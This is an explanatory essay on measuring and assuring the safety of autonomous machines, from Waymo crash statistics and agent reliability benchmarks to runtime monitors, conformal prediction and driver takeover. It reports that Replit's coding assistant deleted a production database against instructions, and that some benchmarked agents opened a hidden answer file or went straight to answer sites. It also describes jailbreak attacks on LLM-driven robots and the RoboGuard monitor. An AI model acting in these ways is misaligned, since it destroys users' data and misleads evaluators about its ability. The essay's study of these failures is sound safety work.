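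Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, however. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. A speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the others. The Waymo was stationary, but the death should be counted because the national death rate includes every death, whoever caused it. One death in n miles raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.74/n. Counting that death alone, the limit for Waymo is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human figure of 1.09. The best single estimate is only 0.37, about a third of the human figure. This is encouraging, but Waymo's true death rate could still be higher than that of human drivers. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test fatalities separately. In August,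 *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reported another fatal crash, which falls outside the period and the five cities.

Waymo has also tried to make up for the shortage of miles with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in the place of one driver or the other. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about the kinds of crash that kill people now, but they can't reveal a new kind that only a driverless car would cause.

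Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they support a firmer comparison. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% fewer. Over the whole distance, Waymo's cars had about 183 of these crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% lower, at about 3 instead of 58. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be due to an unfair comparison.

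Waymo takes its human crash figures from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate for injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that people don't report 32% of them to the police. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

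The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Its benchmark is the average of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and people in old cars with few safety features. That average is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes the streets safer, but it is less helpful to a careful, sober driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest available comparison uses insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than all cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, but the comparison still includes drunk drivers.

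Another objection is that Waymo's cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt. This must account for some of the reduction in injuries. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. A smaller weakness is that the count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when it stops abruptly and two cars behind it swerve into each other. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but driverless cars may be more prone to stopping abruptly.

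Outside researchers have reached similar results with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read the descriptions in the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Because companies have had to report even trivial contact, the researchers counted only crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the total. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, though two of the three had to agree on every case.

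The results varied considerably between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the reduction as 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, with a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Yet Waymo's own figures show the largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and count different crashes, and a car can avoid most crashes that injure people while still having many minor ones. Anyone quoting a single percentage should say which crashes it covers.

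Other drivers seem to cause many of the remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 reports of crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by someone else. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

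None of this evidence extends far beyond the conditions in which Waymo collected it. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures also include almost no driving in snow, and they exclude freeways because Waymo has driven only a limited distance on them. They don't show that other companies' cars are safe either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring. One of the main gaps is that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

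### What a software update does to the count

Waymo's published total of 271 million miles pools all the versions of its software and hardware, which it has changed many times since it started. Strictly, miles driven by an old version are evidence about a new one only if the new one is no worse, which is what the evidence was supposed to show. An update could reduce ordinary collisions but introduce a rare, fatal mistake that every car would make, because they all run the same software.

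Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives an update every four weeks, so that each version covers 20 million miles. Human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 13. If an update made the cars as bad as human drivers, the company would notice within the month. But 20 million miles without a death would only put an upper limit of 15 per 100 million miles on the death rate, nearly fourteen times the human rate. Because each version is replaced after 20 million miles, the company could not show that any of them matches human drivers on deaths, however long the fleet runs.

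Waymo defends pooling miles across software versions by arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that recent versions account for most of the distance. Both points are fair. The pooled record supports the conclusion that Waymo's development process has produced safe cars so far, and it is reasonable to expect that to continue. But it doesn't establish that a particular release is safe, and Waymo doesn't use it for that. Waymo tests each candidate against acceptance criteria before release, then uses the crash record to check whether those criteria are good enough.

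*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) takes the strict view and applies it to every kind of AI. It argues that evidence is no longer valid once the model, the data it draws on or its tools change, and that the developer must then retest whatever the change affects. An AI agent can change in this way without the deployer doing anything. If the hospital's purchasing agent uses a language model that another company hosts and updates, the agent may have changed between passing its tests in March and placing orders in June.

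### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

AI agents lack even an imperfect public record like Waymo's. Pan and colleagues point out that people who collect reports of AI failures rarely record how many tasks or hours of use the failures occurred in. Developers instead rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and usually publish the average success rate.

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of completing eight in a row. To have a 95% chance, it needs to succeed on 99.4% of tasks.

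The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose two purchasing agents both average 90%. The steady one always handles nine kinds of order correctly and always fails on a tenth, while the erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every order. If the hospital repeats the same order eight times, the steady agent gets all eight right for nine of the ten kinds, but the erratic agent has only a 43% chance of doing so for any kind. The hospital can also find the kind of order that the steady agent gets wrong and exclude it from the mandate, which wouldn't work for the erratic agent because it can fail on any kind.

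Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and turned them into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1. They tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in 2024 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The agents were tested on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings.

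The ranges in this table come from the team's public scoreboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Test | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | How closely results, actions and costs repeat | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, make tools fail, change data formats | Success rate with the change, divided by the normal rate | 0.84–0.99 |
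| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Have another model look for broken rules | 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity | 0.77–1.00 |

The consistency score for results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a disaster on the hundredth would still have an excellent average.

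The agents' success rates ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent was not the most reliable, and its stated confidence was almost no help in identifying its wrong answers. When one success and one failure were picked at random, its confidence was higher for the success only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This undermines any plan that relies on the machine to refer its doubtful cases to a person.

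Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. In the airline simulation, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, which matters to anyone planning to delegate purchasing.

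Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton reports a clear jump in accuracy for the newest models tested, but on the GAIA benchmark neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The tests do not cover the stronger models released since the middle of 2026.

The conclusion depends partly on the scales, though. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and it has little success to lose when someone rewords the task. The agent that succeeded on 16.7% of tasks still scored 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency. Because even the worst agent scored 0.69 for reliability, reliability has less room to rise than accuracy, which explains some of the gap between the two trends. The finding about individual weaknesses, especially the inability to tell good answers from bad,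 does not depend on this comparison and seems more secure.

In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give further reasons why they might be wrong. If reliability kept improving at the rate they found, it would be perfect in three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, and they put that level at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

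The work also shows how easily a benchmark can mislead. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When they audited their own software, they found that agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers, and that some had gone straight to websites that host them. They blocked access to both and reran the tests. A hospital that buys an agent because of its published score is relying on someone having checked the benchmark for such problems. It would do better to write fifty of its own typical orders, reword each a few times and test the agent repeatedly on every version.

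### Proving that a robot chooses correctly

Within limits, a proof can cover all of a machine's behaviour, while testing covers only a sample. In a talk summarised by Fisher and colleagues, Michael Fisher argues that robots in critical roles need verification that goes beyond probabilistic estimates. Louise Dennis and Fisher describe one way to do this in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023).

One approach starts by separating the part of the robot that makes high-level decisions from the parts that see and move. The decision-making part is a program called a rational agent, which works with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A "belief" is an entry in memory, such as "person ahead" or "lift available", which the sensing software adds or removes. A plan is a rule such as "if the goal is to reach ward 6 and the lift is available, call the lift". Because the beliefs and rules are written out,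 the developer can inspect how the program reaches a decision.

The developer then states a property that must always hold. For the delivery robot it might be

always (believes "person ahead" → does not choose "advance")

A tool called a model checker runs the program through every sequence of beliefs that the sensing software could supply, including ones that no tester would think of. If the program can break the rule, the tool returns a sequence of events that leads to the violation, and the developer can fix the fault. If the tool checks every possibility and finds no violation, it has proved that the program follows the rule. Twenty yes-or-no beliefs have 1,048,576 combinations, which a computer can search. A camera can produce far too many different images to search, so Dennis and Fisher keep the camera out of this part.

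The proof shows that the robot never chooses to advance when it believes someone is in the way, but the robot can still run into people. If the sensing software misses a child in a dark corridor, the robot lacks the belief "person ahead" and advances, which the proof allows. If the software misses one person in 10,000 and the robots meet 500 people a day, they will miss someone about every 20 days, however much is proved about their decisions.

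The property can also be the wrong one. A robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.7 metres to stop. If the sensing software adds "person ahead" only when someone is half a metre away, the robot will decide correctly and still hit them.

The proof removes one source of failure completely and shows where the rest must lie. This is especially useful for rare situations, where there would be the least test data. The proof is also relevant to Fisher's requirement that people be able to believe a robot decides for their benefit. Since good outcomes can result from luck, testing outcomes alone cannot show that the robot chose well, but a property such as "never choose a faster route over a safer one" concerns the choice itself.

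The method does not apply directly to an agent built on a large language model, which has no list of beliefs and rules to search, only billions of numbers that jointly determine its output. A developer can still write a small rule-based program that sits between the model and the outside world, and prove properties of that program.

### Monitors with a simpler controller behind them

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the machine in operation and intervenes when the machine is about to break a limit. Lui Sha set out the classic design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The machine normally runs on a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, with a simpler, less capable controller that engineers understand thoroughly as a backup. The monitor switches to the backup early enough for the backup to keep the machine safe.

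The timing of the switch depends on the robot's stopping distance and how often the monitor checks. If the delivery robot needs 0.7 metres to stop and the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the robot may travel 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor must apply the brakes at 0.8 metres. The guarantee depends only on the monitor, the distance sensor and the brakes, so it holds however complex or unpredictable the navigation software is.

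The design needs a simple action that is safe, and stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. The design also needs a limit that a sensor can easily measure, such as distance or speed. Software agents are easier to stop than robots, but it is harder to write limits for them. Some limits are still simple, and a monitor can readily refuse any order above £500 or any command that deletes a database. Such a monitor would have helped in a case cited by Rabanser and colleagues, where the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. But no simple rule can detect that an email to a supplier is misleading.

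Robots that take their plans from language models combine the two problems. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a monitor for such robots. A separate language model, which does not receive the user's instructions, turns general safety rules into precise constraints about the places and objects around the robot. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these constraints and corrects it where they conflict. When the researchers attacked the robots with prompts designed to elicit dangerous behaviour, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

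That is a large improvement, but it is not a guarantee. If attempts were independent and each had a 2.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 40 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The conventional program can guarantee that a plan satisfies the constraints, but a language model wrote the constraints, and nobody has proved that they are the right ones. As with the beliefs in Dennis and Fisher's work, a proof about one component depends on the input it gets from another.

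### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is meant to show how tests, proofs and monitors fit together, and where they do not. Pan and colleagues insist that the argument specify what counts as a failure and the conditions in which the system will operate, because evidence means little without them. Waymo uses the term "safety case" for the argument that its cars are fit to drive without a person.

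Suppose the hospital wants to claim that its delivery robots will hit someone less than once in ten years when operating on floors 1 to 4 at no more than 1 metre per second. It might support that claim with four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software chooses to stop whenever it believes a person is ahead | Proof by model checking | The belief may be false |
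| The camera system detects people ahead | 30,000 staged encounters without a miss | Real corridors may differ |
| The robot stops within 0.7 metres | Brake tests with a full load | Brakes wear and floors get wet |
| A separate laser monitor brakes if the camera system misses someone | 3,000 encounters with the camera off, without a miss | The laser may miss the same people |

By the 3/n rule, the camera system misses at most one person in 10,000 and the laser at most one in 1,000. The robots meet 500 people a day, so in the worst case the camera system misses someone every 20 days. If the laser's misses are independent of the camera's, both miss the same person at most once in 10 million encounters, or about once in 55 years. The hospital's claim would then hold by a wide margin.

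The weakest assumption in this argument is that the two sensors fail independently. Suppose both sit at waist height, and one in ten of the people the camera misses are patients who have fallen and are lying on the floor, where the laser cannot detect them either. The joint failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, or once every 200 days. All the test results in the table would still be correct, but the conclusion would be wrong by a factor of 100. Testing more encounters of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The hospital would have to test the laser on the people the camera is most likely to miss, or mount it at ankle height.

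The same fault can occur when one AI agent checks another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same tasks. Multiplying their separate failure rates therefore greatly underestimated how often they would fail together. If a hospital has a second copy of its purchasing agent review the first one's orders, the second copy may miss the same mistakes that the first one made.

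People can also write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Someone with no stake in the outcome should therefore try to find flaws in an assurance case before anyone relies on it.

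A good case also makes updates easier to handle. If the developer replaces the camera software, the proof about decisions and the brake tests remain valid, but someone has to stage the 30,000 encounters again. The laser also needs checking, because the new software may miss different people than the old software did.

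## Making the machine ask for help, hand back control or stop

An assurance case can support a claim about how often a machine will fail, but it cannot identify which decisions will be wrong. If the machine can detect when a decision is doubtful, it can hand that decision to a person or stop before it does any harm.

### The value of recognising likely mistakes

The roboticist Michael Milford calls this ability introspection. In his contribution to the seminar that Fisher and colleagues reported, he predicts that many robots will work alongside people instead of entirely unsupervised, and so will need to "know when they don't know". He argues that, for critical work, a system with no introspection will often be far worse than a slightly less accurate one with good introspection.

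The table tests this with three imaginary robots that each make 1,000 decisions. It assumes that a person answers every question correctly.

| Robot | Mistakes | Questions | Mistakes that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% accurate, never asks | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 96% accurate, asks about 90% of its mistakes and 5% of its correct decisions | 40 | 84 | 4 |
| 96% accurate, asks equally often but at random | 40 | 84 | 37 |

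The second robot makes twice as many mistakes as the first, but only a fifth as many take effect. If each question takes £3 of someone's time, preventing those 16 mistakes costs £252, which is worth paying when a mistake costs more than about £16. The third robot interrupts people as often as the second, yet almost twice as many mistakes take effect as with the first.

Milford's argument therefore depends on how well the machine's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. The less accurate robot beats the more accurate one only if it asks for help in more than half of the cases it would otherwise get wrong. The AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were closer to the third robot than to the second, because their stated confidence barely distinguished their successes from their failures.

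### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A language model may report 90% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, corrects for this using the model's record on past cases. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots that take their plans from a language model, and called the result KnowNo.

Their example is a kitchen robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the software reads off the probability that the model gave to each one. To decide whether those probabilities justify acting, the developer and the robot go through four steps:

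1. The developer collects past cases, say 99 of them, and marks the right option in each. The score for a case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model nearly ruled out the right answer.
2. The developer sorts the scores and takes one as the threshold. With N cases and an error target of ε, it is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. For 99 cases and a 10% target, that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.80.
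3. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose score would be 0.80 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.20.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both options remain and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.85, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

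The 90th score is the right threshold because, if the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, it does not exceed the threshold, and the right option stays in.

### What the guarantee covers

Stated exactly, the guarantee is

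P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is an average over both the choice of past cases and the new case. A particular set of 99 past cases may be unlucky, and the true rate for one set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by using 400 cases and tightening the threshold until the target would hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

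In the kitchen trials, the target was for the robot to choose a correct plan 85% of the time. It did so 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help, but it asked in 67% of trials. It completed the task in only 76% of trials because the arm sometimes failed to carry out the plan, and the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and that the person gives the right answer.

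The target also doesn't limit how often the robot errs when it acts alone. The kitchen robot acted alone in 33% of trials and chose a wrong plan in 13% of all trials. If all the wrong plans came from trials in which it acted alone, it was wrong in 39% of those trials. Because the target is an average, a robot can also meet it while often dropping the right option for dangerous requests, if it nearly always keeps the right option for ordinary ones.

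A robot could meet any target for task success by asking for help every time. When Ren and colleagues substituted a weaker language model, KnowNo still reached its target, but its rate of asking for help rose to 86%. A buyer should therefore check both the success rate and the rate of asking for help.

The rank argument fails if the new case differs in kind from the old ones. Statisticians call the condition exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same however one reorders the scores. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves how much of the guarantee survives a change in conditions:

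P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε − ρ

Here ρ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. Suppose the hospital opens a new wing, and a fifth of its robot's instructions now concern places and objects unlike any in the past cases. Then ρ is 0.2, and a 90% guarantee falls to 70%. In practice, nobody knows ρ in advance.

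The machine's own behaviour can also change the cases it meets. The paper on multi-agent systems warns that the guarantee may therefore lapse when an update alters that behaviour. Even within one job, a robot's early choices affect what it faces next, so Ren and colleagues treat a whole sequence of steps as a single case and score it by its worst step. Labelling 400 cases took them from an hour and a half to four hours, so it is practical for a developer to recalibrate after each update.

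A later test suggests the method may not transfer easily. *AmbiK* (2025) repeated the kitchen experiment on the original data and got similar results, with 79% success and requests for help in 85% of cases. On a new set of kitchen tasks, however, the score for how well the options the method kept covered the user's intention never rose above 0.36 with any of the language models tested.

### Newer robots that ask

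KnowNo assumes that the arm can carry out whichever plan the robot picks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A model that handles images and text judges which outcome fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice, and conformal prediction selects the options to keep. If only one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it asks a question, such as which bin the cup should go in. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to steer the arm and later learns from the correction.

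When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in 6% of its steps. The figure was 10% when a person watched throughout and intervened at will, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed. Asking questions also raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, or only three more successes in 20 trials. The intervention figures count a question as one step, which seems fair because answering takes much less effort than steering an arm.

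A robot can meet a guarantee on how rarely it misses a need for help and still ask for help too often. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, worked with a robot arm in a toy kitchen and set conformal prediction to miss at most 20% of the steps where the arm needed help. In familiar conditions it caught 82% of them, as guaranteed, but only about a third of its requests were necessary. A small neural network trained on steps labelled by an expert caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were necessary. When the researchers rearranged the objects and added new ones, every method did worse. The conformal method still caught most of the steps that needed help, but it raised many false alarms.

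Labelling each step takes an expert's time, so Karli and colleagues also trained a network using only whether each run succeeded. It asked for help less often in successful runs, 0.12 times per run instead of 0.71, but in failed runs it typically asked at about the eighth step instead of the sixth. For a robot carrying glassware, that delay could matter more than the extra interruptions.

All these methods estimate whether the robot needs help, but a person may not be able to help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot on records of whether past interventions helped, so that it asks when help is likely to improve the outcome. In simulation and in a study with physical robots, this reduced unnecessary alerts and helped novice supervisors without slowing down experts.

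### Language-model agents that should ask

Software agents can usually wait for an answer, so asking for help should suit them better than it suits robots. Getting them to notice that they need help is harder. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and hid or muddled several pieces of information in each. An agent could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague answered only those about the hidden or muddled information.

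With full information and three attempts at each task, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks. When they had to work out what to ask, the best solved about 40% and the worst about 5%. On the programming tasks, the best solved only about 10%. The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's questions covered only 14% of the gaps in the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro's covered 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

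The scoring is strict, because an agent that misses a single gap fails the task. The best agent in the test found 61% of gaps. If its chances of finding each gap were independent, it would find all four in a task only 14% of the time. The models also date from early 2026, and training helps. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

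An agent can also refer decisions it is unsure about to a stronger model. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model handles simulated household tasks and refers a decision to a large one when the probabilities behind its chosen action suggest doubt. Referring about 15% of decisions was enough to match the large model working alone. In one pairing, success rose from 68% to 81%, compared with 78% for the large model alone. But referring decisions at random raised success to 77%, so most of the gain came from using the large model at all rather than from choosing when to use it.

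The signal itself was better than the stated confidence that Rabanser and colleagues measured. When the researchers picked one good step and one bad step at random, the small model was less certain about the bad one 71% of the time. However, another AI model had judged which steps were good. A deployer who rents a model from another company may also not have access to the probabilities.

Asking an agent to state its confidence looks less promising. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. They also show that accurate confidence in each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole job. As with the steady and erratic purchasing agents, the success rate for whole jobs depends on how the mistakes are distributed. An agent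 that reports 95% confidence in each step, and is right 95% of the time, will complete about 60% of its ten-step jobs without error if its mistakes are independent, but up to 95% if they all fall in the same few jobs.

A hospital should therefore not let its purchasing agent alone decide when to ask a person. Fixed rules can require the agent to ask before it places any order with a new supplier or deletes any records. The agent can ask more questions when it is in doubt, but it can never skip the required ones.

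### Handing control back to a driver

When a machine asks a question, a person makes one decision, but when it hands back control, the person takes over the whole task, often while the machine is moving. At level 3 on the car makers' scale, the car drives itself and the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it.

*Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* explains that a driver who has been watching a film must rebuild situation awareness as well as take the wheel, which means noticing what is around the car, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* divides the takeover into reacting to the warning, taking hold of the controls and stabilising the car.

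*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers take to take over from the vehicle. It cites an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 takeover cases in the literature, but the averages behind that figure range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Two experiments show how much individual takeovers vary. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* timed drivers from the request to their first active input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* timed them until they pressed a takeover button, and then until they had regained control.

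The last two columns show how far a car travels in that time at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) if it does not slow down.

| Measure | Mean | Range | Distance at mean | Distance at longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages in the literature | 2.72 s | 0.69–19.79 s | 82 m | 594 m |
| Request to first input | 3.98 s | 1.10–16.30 s | 119 m | 489 m |
| Request to button | 3.12 s | 1.95–5.55 s | 94 m | 167 m |
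| Button to control | 3.89 s | 0.05–21.20 s | 117 m | 636 m |

The button experiment shows that reaction time alone understates how long drivers need to regain control. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the button but 7 seconds to regain control, by which time the car would have covered 210 metres.

Seven seconds is also a common allowance for the entire handback in research on distracted drivers, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that it may be too short. In the experiment with a mean of 3.98 seconds, the standard deviation was 1.85 seconds. If the times were normally distributed, drivers would need more than 7 seconds just to make their first input in about one takeover in 20. Real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so averages are a particularly poor basis for design.

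Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time to take over improves outcomes up to a point and then worsens them, partly because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a margin. In the studies where they could calculate this margin, it averaged 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, which together amount to about 260 metres of road. Many of the studies they reviewed used driving simulators, and they note that times in real cars can differ substantially.

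A late request to take over leaves even an alert driver almost no chance to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their steering systems. On average, one car issued its request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 30 metres per second, they would travel about 17 and 14 metres in those times.

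A handback within seconds therefore does not protect a driver who was not watching. The driver has to take over when they know least about the road and the situation has become too difficult for the car. The handback also depends on the car detecting the problem early, and a car that has mistaken a lorry for open sky will not request it. A warning that comes too late or never comes does not help a driver who has looked away, as the supervisor of an Uber test car did shortly before it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

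These times do not apply to software agents, but a person who takes over from one still has to work out what it has done. That is difficult when the agent hands back forty half-edited files with no summary.

### Reaching a safe state first

Alternatively, the machine can make itself safe before involving anyone. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites researchers who found that drivers sometimes had almost no chance of stabilising the car after a takeover, and who recommended that in such cases the car should stop automatically without asking the driver to take over.

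A car can also request a takeover without relying on the response. The paper on lane changes compares the time a driver needs with the time available, which it calculates as

time available = (distance to hazard − minimum safe distance) / speed

If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a hazard 250 metres away and must stay at least 40 metres from it, the driver has 7 seconds to take over. If the driver needs 8, the car brakes or steadies itself while it escalates the warning. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a simulated car that let some drivers sleep in a reclined seat. The car gave a 30-second warning, during which it could travel 900 metres at motorway speed, and then came to a standstill.

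Once the machine is in a safe state, a person can advise it. Suppose a driverless car meets roadworks where the cones contradict the lane markings. It pulls in where it will not block traffic and sends its camera images to a remote assistant. The assistant tells it to follow the cones, and the car then decides when it is safe to move. If the connection fails, the car stays parked. When beds block the corridor, the hospital's delivery robot could move into an alcove and ask a porter whether to wait or take another route.

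Remote assistance seems clearly better than a rapid handback, because a slow answer causes a delay instead of a crash. It still requires enough people to answer, even when a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a district and every car needs help at once. Remote assistants see only what the cameras show and can give bad advice, so the car has to keep checking for obstacles while it follows their instructions.

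### When stopping is dangerous

Yuan and colleagues argue that a robot should not always stop when it is uncertain. A driverless car that halts in a motorway lane, for instance, could be hit from behind. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes 2 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 135 metres to stop. If the stationary car is just round a bend, the driver may not have that much room.

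The car would do better to continue slowly to an exit or pull onto the hard shoulder. But it has to do so with whatever still works, and a car that has lost its cameras may be unable to find the hard shoulder. Designers therefore need several fallbacks in order of preference, with stopping in the lane and switching on the hazard lights as the last resort. They also need to give the fallback its own sensors, power and brakes where they can, so that one fault does not disable both normal driving and the fallback.

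Cutting the power to a robot arm that is holding a load can be the worst choice. If the gripper opens, a box held 1.5 metres up reaches the floor in just over half a second, too quickly for most people to get out of the way. If the gripper springs shut and the joints lock when the power fails, the box stays in the air, but someone then has to get it down. The arm should therefore lower the box before the power is cut, if the fault allows. But if the arm has pinned a person against a wall, locking the joints would keep the person trapped.

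Software can also stop at a bad moment. Suppose an AI agent is moving a hospital's 10,000 stock records to a new database, deleting each original as it copies it, and halts after 6,000. Neither database is complete. A buyer who checks the old one may find no record of gloves and order more, while a pharmacist who checks the new one may conclude that the hospital doesn't stock a drug that is on the shelf.

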